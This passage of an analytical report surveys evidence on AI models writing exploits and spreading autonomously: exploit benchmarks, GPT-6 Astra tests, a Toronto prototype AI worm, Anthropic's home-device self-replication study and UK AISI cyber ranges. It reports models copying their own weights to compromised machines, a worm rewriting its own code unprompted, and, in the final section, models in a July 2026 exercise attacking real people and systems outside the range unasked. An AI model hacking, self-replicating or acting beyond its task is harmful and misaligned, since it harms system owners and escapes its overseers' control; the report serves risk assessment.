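|---|---|---|
| Crashes by Mythos Preview | 14, in about 3 hours | 18, within 6 hours, for about $2,200 |
| Working exploits by Mythos Preview | 8, in about 12 hours | 8, for $15,700 |
| Working exploits by Opus 4.8 | 2 | 0 |

Each Windows exploit therefore cost about $2,000. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of these. It gained full privileges through one that Microsoft had rated "unlikely". Xiao and colleagues point out that Microsoft assumes a human attacker in its ratings.

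Xiao and colleagues counted only the fastest of three attempts for each flaw, so these times leave out the slower and failed attempts that an attacker would also have to pay for. Mythos Preview was more reliable than Opus 4.8 in the Firefox crash test. When the researchers repeated the test 50 times for each flaw, Mythos Preview triggered 7 of the 18 flaws every time, while Opus 4.8 triggered only one every time.

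The human baseline is the weakest part of the study, because Xiao and colleagues compare the models with past incidents rather than with human experts timed on the same patches. Attackers released WannaCry 59 days after Microsoft's patch, and a public exploit for the Citrix Bleed flaw took about two weeks in 2023. In a 2020 analysis by Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

The WannaCry figure doesn't measure how long it takes to write an exploit from a patch, because the worm's developers used an exploit leaked from the NSA. The other figures have a milder version of this problem, because they show when an exploit appeared, not how many hours it took to write. A skilled team that started on the day of the patch might have needed only a few days. I think the claim that models are much faster than people is probably right, but the study can't show by how much.

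The comparison with patching speed is better supported. Xiao and colleagues cite Microsoft's Autopatch service, which installs updates across a company's fleet, as an example of fairly quick patching. Autopatch typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of a fleet and doesn't force a restart until day 11. An exploit that exists within a day or two of the patch leaves most of those machines exposed for about a week. Firefox has a further gap because Mozilla publishes the corrected code before it releases the corrected browser, with a median delay of 19 days for the patches in the study.

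All the Windows exploits require the attacker to be running code on the machine already. They turn limited access into full control but can't spread a worm from one computer to another, so none of them is an elite exploit by GovAI's definition.

### The effect of standard defences

*ExploitBench* kept V8's defences on throughout. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measured how effective such defences are. It used 898 known flaws, with 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received an input that triggered it but did not receive the patch. The model had one attempt of up to two hours to retrieve a secret that only unauthorised code could reach. An AI judge then checked that it had used the assigned flaw rather than another.

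With the defences off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws, GPT-5.5 on 120 and GPT-5.4 on 54. No other model succeeded on more than 15. Wang and colleagues then switched the defences on and repeated the tasks each model had solved.

| Model | Solved with defences off | Still solved with defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| All others | 38 | 0 |

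Standard defences therefore stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and 82% of GPT-5.5's. They stopped every exploit by the weaker models, so a test without defences would exaggerate the danger from those models most.

With defences on, Mythos Preview solved 45 of the 898 flaws in ExploitGym (5%) and 18 of the 41 in ExploitBench (44%). The gap remains if we look only at V8, where it solved 17 of 185 flaws in ExploitGym (9%). Several features of the tests could explain the gap. ExploitBench supplied the patch and allowed three attempts. It also drew its flaws from a collection of V8 exploits, while ExploitGym includes many that an automated tool found and that may be impossible to exploit. The two-hour limit also mattered, since Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks after two hours when the researchers allowed it six.

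The strict definition of success also excludes attacks through a flaw other than the intended one, which are dangerous because an attacker wouldn't care which flaw the model used. Mythos Preview captured the secret on 226 tasks, 69 more than its official score, because it sometimes found and used another flaw. GPT-5.5 did so 90 times.

ExploitGym is not fully independent of the companies whose models it ranks. Academics designed it, but its authors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic itself ran the trials of Mythos Preview. Anthropic also ran the Claude models on ExploitBench, where Lee and Brumley checked the results. Cheng and colleagues, in their account of both benchmarks, credit Mythos Preview with 21 complete attacks on ExploitBench instead of 18 because they include successes from a second version of the test, in which the software prompts a model to keep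 going or wrap up.

Cheng and colleagues also tested the model on 12 flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The model exploited all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model. The result is relevant to cryptocurrency theft, but smart contracts have little in common with the software that runs a company's fleet.

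### GPT-6 Astra

By September 2026 ExploitBench was also close to its ceiling. Mythos 5.1 completed the attack in 222 of 410 runs, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra. According to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the score combines everything the model achieved in five attempts at each flaw. A score of 100% therefore doesn't mean that every attempt succeeded.

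OpenAI suspected that some of the flaws were in Astra's training data. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published one that it recalled. Carlini and colleagues had seen something similar when Mythos Preview cited published walkthroughs for a few Linux flaws.

OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives Astra's score as 39.0%, compared with 11.5% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Memory can't explain all of the drop from 100% to 39%, because the lower figure appears to be the share of attempts that ended in a complete attack, a harsher measure than the best of five. The lower figure is still the better guide to how Astra would handle a newly published flaw. Astra also found and used two zero-days during the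 test.

OpenAI then had experts supervise Astra as it attacked a browser and an operating system with strong protections. According to Gooding, the experts checked safety and results but could not suggest ideas, and the model could split the work among up to 64 copies of itself. After 29 hours it had a browser exploit that escaped the process sandbox and ran commands on the computer. The experts then noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release, and Astra adapted the exploit to that release in another 12 hours. It also took no more than 12 hours to find a way to get full privileges on the operating system.

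This is the best evidence so far that a model can do what the Firefox tests left out. The browser still had to open a file prepared by the attacker, so the exploit would not meet GovAI's requirement that the user do nothing. An exploit that Mythos Preview wrote for FreeBSD, an operating system used mainly on servers, comes closer. It let an outsider take full control of a machine remotely, without a password or a click, through a 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing service. But it works only on FreeBSD machines running this service, which are far less common than the Windows computers that EternalBlue could attack.

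*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, draws more cautious conclusions. Irregular worked with OpenAI to test the model on 226 challenges, using real, current software and devices with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any of the hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no success against a fully hardened target. It also ran its browser challenge with the sandbox off. Irregular and OpenAI may have reached different conclusions because they chose different targets or gave the model different amounts of time.

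### People with and without a model

None of these tests has a human control group, so none directly measures uplift. Researchers have run controlled trials in neighbouring fields. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use several models with novices who had none, and compared both groups with experts and with models working alone. This design lets researchers see whether a person improves or worsens the model's results.

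*Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes a trial that recruited freelance developers, with a target of 60, to repair security flaws with and without help from a model. Participants had to pass at least one of two training exercises for their results to count. The same design could be used to test exploit writing, but teaching freelancers to attack software would raise ethical problems.

Without a trial, the evidence on uplift comes from anecdotes and inference. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find remotely exploitable flaws overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning. But these were professional engineers at the company that built the model, with its test software and experienced colleagues nearby. The model may provide uplift even to experts. One of the ExploitBench researchers had discussed a plan of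 attack with another expert, and they had dismissed it as too complex, but Mythos Preview carried it out.

In most of the tests, the model worked alone after the first instruction. This suggests that someone who could never have written an exploit would gain nearly all of the model's ability, provided they could get access to it, set up a target to practise on and recognise a working result. A state team that already writes exploits would gain mainly in speed and cost, but the tests give no baseline for either.

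### What separates a test from an attack

An exploit that passes a test has worked on one known version of a program, on a machine the researchers prepared. Lee and Brumley warn against reading their scores as a rate of real attacks, since they didn't test whether an exploit still works when the attacker is unsure of the version. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that some of their Linux exploits would probably break on a kernel built with different settings. Xiao and colleagues add that an attacker has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, all of which takes time and money.

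A little evidence suggests that Astra's better exploit writing didn't make it better at staying hidden. In Irregular's smaller tests, Astra succeeded at finding and exploiting flaws 100% of the time, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its success rate at evasion was 52%, compared with Sol's 51%.

Reliability matters much more to a worm than to someone attacking a single server. In the earlier example of a worm that doubles every hour among 100,000 vulnerable machines, an exploit that works half the time would halve *K*. The worm would then need about 33 hours to infect half the machines instead of 16.6, and its failures might crash computers and alert their owners. An attacker who wants to take over a central deployment system needs the exploit to work once, so "best of three attempts" is a fairly realistic measure of that threat, as long as a failed attempt doesn't give the attacker away.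 The same measure greatly overstates how well an exploit would work in a worm.

The published descriptions of these tests list no endpoint management system or update server among the targets. Most of the targets are browser engines, operating system kernels and open-source components, and most of the flaws involve errors in how a program handles memory. ExploitGym leaves out Windows, iOS and Android. The closest match to a management server may be a widely used database in Irregular's challenges. Astra found a zero-day in it that let anyone with network access run commands with the database's privileges.

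Attackers have used a different kind of flaw against management servers. REvil bypassed the login of Kaseya's VSA, and the WSUS flaw was in how the server processed the data it received. Such flaws are often easier to exploit than those in V8. Lee and Brumley describe attacks on web applications as essentially a single step, without the long construction that a browser exploit requires. A model that can defeat V8's protections could therefore probably exploit a flaw like Kaseya's once it had found one. Finding one may be harder, because management products are usually closed-source and the attacker would need a copy to experiment on.

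The Windows results are less directly relevant. An intruder who gains SYSTEM privileges on one office computer can look for passwords in its memory, as NotPetya did, and one of those may belong to an administrator who controls the whole fleet. A test that ends when the model gains those privileges can't show whether it would find such a password or be able to use it. Tests on whole simulated networks come closer to measuring these abilities.

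## The Toronto prototype worm and Anthropic's estimate for home devices

In June 2026, researchers in Toronto and Cambridge published *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), which describes a prototype worm they released into a simulated company network. They report that it copied itself to an average of 20 of the network's 33 machines in a week, with no person directing it. In October, two researchers at Anthropic argued that small AI models may soon be able to spread across cheap household devices. The Toronto experiment is the stronger evidence because its worm broke into machines and went on spreading from them, though in conditions that made this easy.

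### How the Toronto worm chose its attacks

WannaCry relied on one exploit, so it could not infect a machine with the right patch. The Toronto worm uses a language model to choose an attack for each machine. When a copy of the worm finds a machine, it examines the software running there, and the model suggests a likely weakness. The copy tries an attack and gives the model the result. If the attack fails, the model can suggest another, and after repeated failures the copy moves on to a different machine. If the copy gains administrator rights, it installs a new copy, which looks for its own targets.

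The open-weight model dates from 2025 and runs on a single data-centre graphics processor (GPU). Guan and colleagues did not retrain it. They withheld its name and much of the software around it so that criminals could not easily copy the worm. Small models like this one had done badly in earlier hacking tests, and Guan and colleagues think the main reason was a lack of technical knowledge, not poor reasoning. Their software therefore gave the model relevant information at each stage of the attack.

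Most office computers can't run such a model, and neither can a security camera. In the worm's design, copies on machines with a suitable GPU run the model, and copies on weaker machines send prompts to those copies. The attacker doesn't need an account with an AI company, so no company could stop the worm by closing an account, and the victims pay for the computing.

The main experiment did not test that last feature. The researchers had only 30 GPUs and wanted to run several simulated networks at once, so they used a shared pool of GPUs in the laboratory to run the model for every copy of the worm. In a separate test, the worm set up the model on a captured GPU in 22 of 32 attempts. The evidence that such a worm could run entirely on stolen hardware therefore combines two experiments.

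### What happened in 15 runs

Each run lasted seven days and began with one infected machine inside the network. The other machines were Linux and Windows servers, workstations and simulated connected devices. The researchers had planted at least one weakness on every target, including EternalBlue on one.

| Average per run | Number | Share of the 33 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws correctly identified | 31.3 | not applicable |
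| Machines taken over with administrator's rights | 23.1 | 70% |
| Machines running a new copy of the worm | 20.4 | 62% |

Guan and colleagues write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but their own numbers give 23.1 of 33 machines, or 70%. The 73.8% figure is 23.1 divided by 31.3, the number of flaws identified, so it appears to describe how often the worm could exploit a flaw it had found. Their figure of 61.8% for machines running a copy is correct, and Live Science reported that figure.

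Attempts to take over a machine succeeded 44% of the time. In two thirds of the failures, the model had found the right flaw and a suitable method but wrote code that didn't work, for instance because of a misplaced quotation mark. In another quarter, it identified the type of flaw but not its exact location.

The worm made up for this by trying again. If each success took over a new machine, 23.1 successes at a rate of 44% imply about 53 attempts per run, or roughly one and a half per machine. A later copy could attack a machine that an earlier one had failed to take over, and it might try a different approach. It might also have a password that another copy had found elsewhere, since the copies shared them.

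Guan and colleagues also give success rates of 52% for published software flaws and 55% for more general weaknesses, such as default passwords. Both are higher than the overall 44% because they count every machine equally. In the overall rate, a difficult machine on which ten attempts failed counts ten times.

The worm succeeded in 72% of attempts to turn limited access to a machine into full control, mostly on Linux, but in fewer than half of the equivalent attacks on Windows. This difference matters for companies whose staff mainly use Windows laptops. The weakness on Windows may not last, because Guan and colleagues attribute it to the model's poor grasp of Windows' text commands, which a better model could correct.

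The worm rewrote its own code several times after an attack failed, though nobody had told it to improve itself. The researchers therefore couldn't rely on its records of which machines it had infected, so they checked the machines independently, which makes the averages more trustworthy. The paper was still under peer review when they released it, and other researchers can't easily repeat the experiment while the model and much of the software remain secret. The team plans to give vetted researchers access.

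### Why one patch would not stop it

Patching a flaw can end an outbreak of a worm that depends on it, but an adaptive worm still has many other ways to break in.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's machines have 20 different weaknesses, each present on 3% of machines independently of the others. A worm with an exploit for one weakness can infect at most 3% of the machines. An adaptive worm that can use any of the 20 can infect 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. If administrators fix the weakness that the first worm uses, that worm has no targets left, but the adaptive worm can still infect 1 − 0.97¹⁹, or about 44%. Patching still helps against the adaptive worm, but administrators would have to fix most of the weaknesses to make a large difference.

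An attacker could try to get the same result by packing 20 fixed exploits into an ordinary worm. NotPetya had two exploits and could also use stolen passwords. Guan and colleagues reply that many weaknesses, such as a badly configured web application, differ from one machine to the next, so nobody can write the attack in advance. The 55% success rate on general weaknesses supports their argument. Researchers could measure how much the model's reasoning adds by releasing a worm with a large library of fixed exploits into the same network and comparing the two worms' results.

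The Toronto worm could also use flaws published after its model was trained. The researchers set up three machines with flaws disclosed in April and May 2026, and the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Two of the flaws let a user with limited rights take over a Linux machine. For these, the worm succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts with only a single document of public exploit instructions.

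This is much easier than the task Xiao and colleagues set Mythos Preview, which had to work out an exploit from the patch alone. The Toronto worm had instructions and needed to adapt them to the machine it was attacking. Guan and colleagues say that it can take in new flaws within hours of their disclosure. In practice, the delay would depend on how soon somebody published usable instructions and how soon the worm's copies received them. The experiment could not measure this delay because the network had no live internet connection.

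Still, instructions can appear within days, as they did for the flaw in Windows' update server. A worm that could use them without a programmer's help would leave administrators less time to install the fix.

### How much harder a real network would be

The simulated network had no antivirus software, no active firewall and nobody watching for intruders. It was also "flat", meaning that every machine could contact every other. Many companies divide their networks so that, for example, a laptop in the sales office can't reach the servers that run a factory. Guan and colleagues accept that even basic divisions would greatly limit the worm. On a well-kept network, the worm would also have to search many secure machines for the few with a weakness, which it didn't have to do in the experiment.

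Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, made a similar criticism of an earlier experiment by Palisade Research, which studies AI risks. According to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, he compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and said the results might look much less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. The Toronto worm's network had less protection than the company he describes, though he was not speaking about that worm.

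The Palisade experiment fills one gap in the Toronto evidence because it required a model to copy its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a machine it had broken into. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.6-27B, running on one GPU, succeeded in 33% of attempts. The larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 6–19%. When the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 carry out the attack and install a Qwen model, it succeeded in 81% of attempts, compared with 6% for the older Opus 4. The copies could go on to attack another target. But each attack began with a deliberately vulnerable web application, so O'Reilly's objection applies here too.

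The Toronto worm was less dangerous than it could have been. It had no zero-days and no means of hiding, and it left obvious traces, such as using the same stolen password on one machine after another. Criminals would have strong reasons to add concealment, but they would also have to get past security software, which the prototype never faced. It's hard to tell whether the missing defences or the missing concealment affected the results more.

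The worm also started from a machine inside the company, so the experiment provides little evidence about how it would spread between organisations, where firewalls usually block the connections it needs. Halstead and Righetti are writing about this wider spread when they argue that elite exploits are the main bottleneck for destructive worms. The Toronto result suggests that an attacker already inside a badly maintained network may not need an elite exploit.

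### Five days to reach half the network

The Toronto worm spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half the network, because it had to query the model hundreds of times about each target. By comparison, WannaCry doubled its number of infected machines in just over an hour.

The number of infected machines initially grew linearly, whereas it accelerates in the model from Staniford and colleagues. This may be because the copies of the worm shared a pool of GPUs. If they all have to wait for the same processors, ten copies may not attack much faster than five.

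If that is the reason, a worm that captured many GPUs could accelerate in a way this experiment did not show. But Guan and colleagues warn that an attacker who began with only one GPU might start more slowly than the laboratory's worm did. The five days are therefore specific to this set-up and aren't a reliable forecast for a real outbreak, particularly as faster hardware and more efficient models would shorten the time needed for each target.

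### What Anthropic tested

A worm that needs data-centre GPUs can run its model only where those GPUs are available. Zhou and Freeman (2026) considered whether cheap household devices could run a model instead, in a post of 12 October titled *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They argue that small models may be "months away" from being able to copy themselves between such devices.

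Zhou and Freeman first bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each, connected them and split a model with roughly 25 billion parameters across them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the boxes together produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day. If an attack on one target took 300 answers of 500 tokens each (both numbers are invented), the boxes would need about four and a half days to write the answers alone. This helps explain why Zhou and Freeman expect a worm of this kind to take days to double.

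The researchers then tested whether a small model, with 9 billion parameters, could get itself running on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on eight of nine types, ranging from small developer boards to Mac computers and data-centre processors. A programmer usually has to adapt ordinary malware to a new kind of device, so a worm with this ability could spread to a greater variety of machines.

The last test came closest to a working worm. The researchers placed an AI agent on one of eight simulated Android devices in a closed network. The agent had to find another device, copy files to it, start a model there and repeat the process. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model that could do all of this. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other.

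But GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, about 25 times as many as the small models that Zhou and Freeman are concerned about, and takes up more than a terabyte. The simulated devices were too small for it, so it ran on a separate server and installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on them instead of copying itself. If someone had switched off the server, the models left on the devices could not have continued, because no small model completed the sequence by itself.

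The devices also had no password protection, as Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* reports. The test therefore involved hardly any hacking and measured whether an agent could copy files and set up software in the right order. Guan and colleagues tested hacking far more thoroughly.

One result is worrying even with these limits. In a test where each copy could leave notes for the next, the success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Unlike an ordinary worm, an AI worm might learn to infect machines better as it spreads, which would make early tests a poor guide to its later performance.

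### The claim of "months away"

Zhou and Freeman forecast that if small models keep improving at their past rate, they will match the level GLM-5.2 has reached by the end of 2026, and that small models that spread by copying their own weights may be possible soon after. This forecast is about when a small model could pass a simplified test. A worm in people's homes would also have to break into devices with some protection, find enough of them close together to run the model, and keep working when owners turn their devices off.

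Zhou and Freeman express some of these reservations themselves, writing that small models can already complete many of the individual steps but make mistakes when they combine them. The Irish Times' *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV* (2026) quotes them as saying that no full "rogue replicator" exists yet. The lack of a confirmed AI-run worm by December 2026 doesn't refute the forecast, because a small model could reach GLM-5.2's level in a test without anyone using it to attack real devices.

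Zhou and Freeman used the Kimwolf botnet, a network of hijacked devices under a criminal's control, to estimate how far such a worm could spread. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) reports that Kimwolf had infected more than two million devices at its peak, most of them off-brand Android TV boxes. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* gives more than 1.8 million for 2025, which may be a count from an earlier date.

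Kimwolf is good evidence that millions of these devices are easy to hijack, but it is less useful as evidence about AI, because its operators built it without a worm of this kind. Someone who only wants a large botnet of TV boxes can apparently get one already, so AI may not help them much. It would mainly make the network harder to shut down. The authorities can try to seize the servers that criminals use to control a botnet, but a worm that makes its own decisions would have no central point to switch off.

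It would also take a long time to reach Kimwolf's size. If every copy needed 15 boxes, two million boxes could hold about 133,000 copies, and starting from one copy, the number of copies would have to double about 17 times to fill them. The table uses three invented doubling times, because Zhou and Freeman say only that doubling would take days.

| Doubling time | Time to fill two million boxes |
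|---|---|
| 2 days | about 5 weeks |
| 4 days | about 10 weeks |
| 7 days | about 17 weeks |

These times are underestimates, since they ignore failures, devices that go offline and the growing difficulty of finding new targets. A company's security team would have weeks to notice a worm that spread this slowly, but at home there is often no one to notice it. Security expert Bruce Schneier told Scripps News that many home devices can't be patched and that the owner's only remedy may be to throw them away.

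Internet providers might have a better chance of detecting the worm. According to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*, each infection would copy several gigabytes to a new device, and the devices that shared a model would produce unusual traffic. The worm could hide by copying itself more slowly, but would then take even longer to spread.

Zhou and Freeman call their estimate rough because it depends on one type of device and one past botnet. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told AFP that the research was consistent with similar findings but that nobody had independently verified it. He thinks people who use AI to improve their attacks are the greater threat at present. Anthropic may also have a commercial interest in the subject. ETV Bharat, which published AFP's article, notes that influential critics accuse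 Anthropic and OpenAI of encouraging fear and regulation to protect themselves from smaller rivals. This possible interest is a good reason for someone outside the company to repeat the measurements, though it doesn't make them wrong.

### What capturing a management server would change

Both worms have to infect machines one at a time. The Toronto worm infected about three a day, while whoever attacked Stryker reportedly used Intune to wipe nearly 80,000 devices in three hours. As far as is known, neither study included an endpoint management system or an update server among its targets, so neither provides direct evidence of whether an AI worm could take over a fleet of devices.

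If a worm captured such a server, the worm's own speed would matter much less, because the server could install a copy on every machine in the fleet, patched or not, usually within hours. The new copies might still be slow to attack anything else, since thousands of laptops would be sending queries to a handful of captured GPUs. But the worm could erase the laptops without using the model again.

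The chance of a worm capturing a management server depends on whether it looks for one. In a company with 10,000 machines, a worm that took 20 at random each week would have only a 0.2% chance of hitting a particular server in its first week. An agent that could recognise a management server and understood what it was for might attack it first. Guan and colleagues told their worm to compromise as many machines as possible, and capturing a management server would be an excellent way to do that. Recognising this takes some knowledge of how companies run their computers, which a language model may well have but a programmer would have to build into an ordinary worm.

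A cloud service such as Intune has no management server on the company's network for the worm to capture, so the worm would need an administrator's account instead. The Toronto worm collects passwords and shares them among its copies, so one copy might find an administrator's login that another could use. But its success rate with stolen credentials was below 50%, and even with the right password, it could be stopped by a second login step or a rule that two administrators must approve a wipe.

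Home devices have no company administrator, but some receive updates from their manufacturer. An attacker who controlled a manufacturer's update server could reach all the devices it serves without using a small model to break into each one. The shortage of computing power that makes Anthropic's hypothetical worm so slow would not limit that attacker.

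## The UK AI Security Institute's tests of whole attacks

Before intruders can misuse an organisation's central deployment system, they usually have to get from an ordinary machine to an administrator's account, which can take dozens of actions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses simulated networks called cyber ranges to test whether AI models can do all of this by themselves. In April 2026 it reported that a model had finished one of its ranges for the first time, and by December two models had finished a much harder one. During a test in July, some models also attacked real people and software outside the range without being asked to.

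### Why a whole attack is harder than one exploit

A test of exploit writing gives the model a single flaw and ends when the exploit works. In a range, the model has to explore the network, break into a machine, find something useful there, such as a password, and use it to reach the next machine. Each step depends on the earlier ones, so a model that is good at every step can still fail at the whole attack.

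Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the model has an independent 95% chance of succeeding at each. Its chance of completing all 32 is 0.95³², or about 19%. The last column of the table shows how much this changes if the model can retry each step once.

| Success rate at each step | All 32 steps, one try each | All 32 steps, up to two tries each |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% |
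| 99% | 72% | over 99% |

The simple calculation is too pessimistic, because models in a range can usually retry or look for another route. But the last column assumes that a second try is as likely to work as the first, which is too optimistic. A model that doesn't understand how a login system works will probably fail at it repeatedly. On a network with a security team, each failed try could also give the intruder away.

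### The Last Ones

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, from first exploration to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. These figures imply that Mythos Preview completed about 18 steps on average in its seven failed attempts, more than half the attack.

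Mythos Preview did much better on isolated tasks. It solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could solve any challenge at that level before April 2025.

AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, a gap of three or more successes between the two versions of Mythos Preview would arise by chance about a quarter of the time even if they were equally good. However, there is other evidence that the newer version was better, because it also finished "Cooling Tower", a range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had never finished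 that range, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its ability to attack the industrial part was never tested.

Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, and the models were still making progress when they reached that limit. An attacker willing to pay for more tokens could therefore expect better results.

Other features of the range made the attack easier than a real one. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and many common security tools were missing. The model also faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. The network in the Toronto worm experiment lacked much the same protections. The two results support each other on badly protected networks, but neither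 shows whether the attacks would work on better protected ones.

### How quickly the models are improving

AISI also estimates how fast models' hacking ability is growing. It has too few ranges to calculate a trend, so it uses short, self-contained tasks instead. It records how long each task takes a human expert, then works out the longest tasks a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this "time horizon" was 16 minutes.

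In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, or growing by a factor of 2.8 a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time since late 2024 to 4.7 months, or a factor of 5.9 a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. At one doubling every 4.7 months, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take almost two years, but Mythos Preview appeared about half a year after Sonnet 4.5 and solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. AISI says it is unclear whether these two models were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

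The estimates have several weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. It had only six long tasks, too few to show how reliably a model completes tasks of that length. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare old and new models, but this limit understates what the new ones can do. Without it, the new models succeed too often for anyone to calculate a time horizon.

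Still, the trend before Mythos Preview doesn't depend on any single model. Leaving out any one of them gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Other researchers' work gives similar figures. Using data on software tasks from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months for hacking tasks since 2024.

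AISI's next range was a step towards measuring how fast models are improving at whole attacks on defended networks, which none of these figures shows.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network with much stronger security. AISI worked with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy.

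The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the network has three separate groups of accounts and machines, for office work, management and research. Administrators have their own protected workstation, and security software runs on the machines. The model had to obtain the password hash of the main administrator in the research group, which is a scrambled form of the password that an intruder can sometimes use to log in directly. The model received no login or hints, and unlike in The Last Ones, AISI did not plant a route to the goal.

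AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results on 1 December.

| Model | Solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | no runs | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

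The gap between Sol and the two Astra models is far larger on Zero Energy than on shorter tests. In Irregular's small network attack exercises, Sol succeeded 94% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 100%. Scores from the different tests aren't strictly comparable, but a small difference at each step can become a large one over a whole attack. In the calculation above, a model that succeeds at each step 94% of the time would finish all 32 steps only 14% of the time.

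Zero Energy comes closer than the exploit tests to measuring whether a model could take over a central deployment system. On a Windows network of this kind, someone with the main administrator's login could probably send harmful code to every machine in the group. But the test ended before any model had to do this.

It also left out the kind of system that Stryker's attackers reportedly used. Zero Energy has no cloud services, whereas most organisations now use a cloud provider to manage their accounts. A model that can compromise an office's own Windows servers may still be unable to take over an Intune administrator's account.

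Because of a set-up error, the models started with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. AISI describes this as starting from "assumed compromise", as an intruder who is already inside would (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The results are therefore little evidence of whether the models could have broken in from the internet. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting positions inside and outside the network separately.

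The network also had security software that worked automatically, but no team to investigate alarms or disconnect machines. A team would have had more than 15 hours to notice something in GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. Help Net Security adds that AISI had to switch off a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because the feature did not work well in the simulation. That may have made the models' task easier, since they were looking for a login secret.

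On the other hand, real networks often contain forgotten servers, outdated programs and careless users, and Zero Energy had none of these. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into the networks of some British companies without human help.

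### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AISI ran a cyber exercise 122 times with seven models on two ranges. The models had internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests and actions. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the test systems and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

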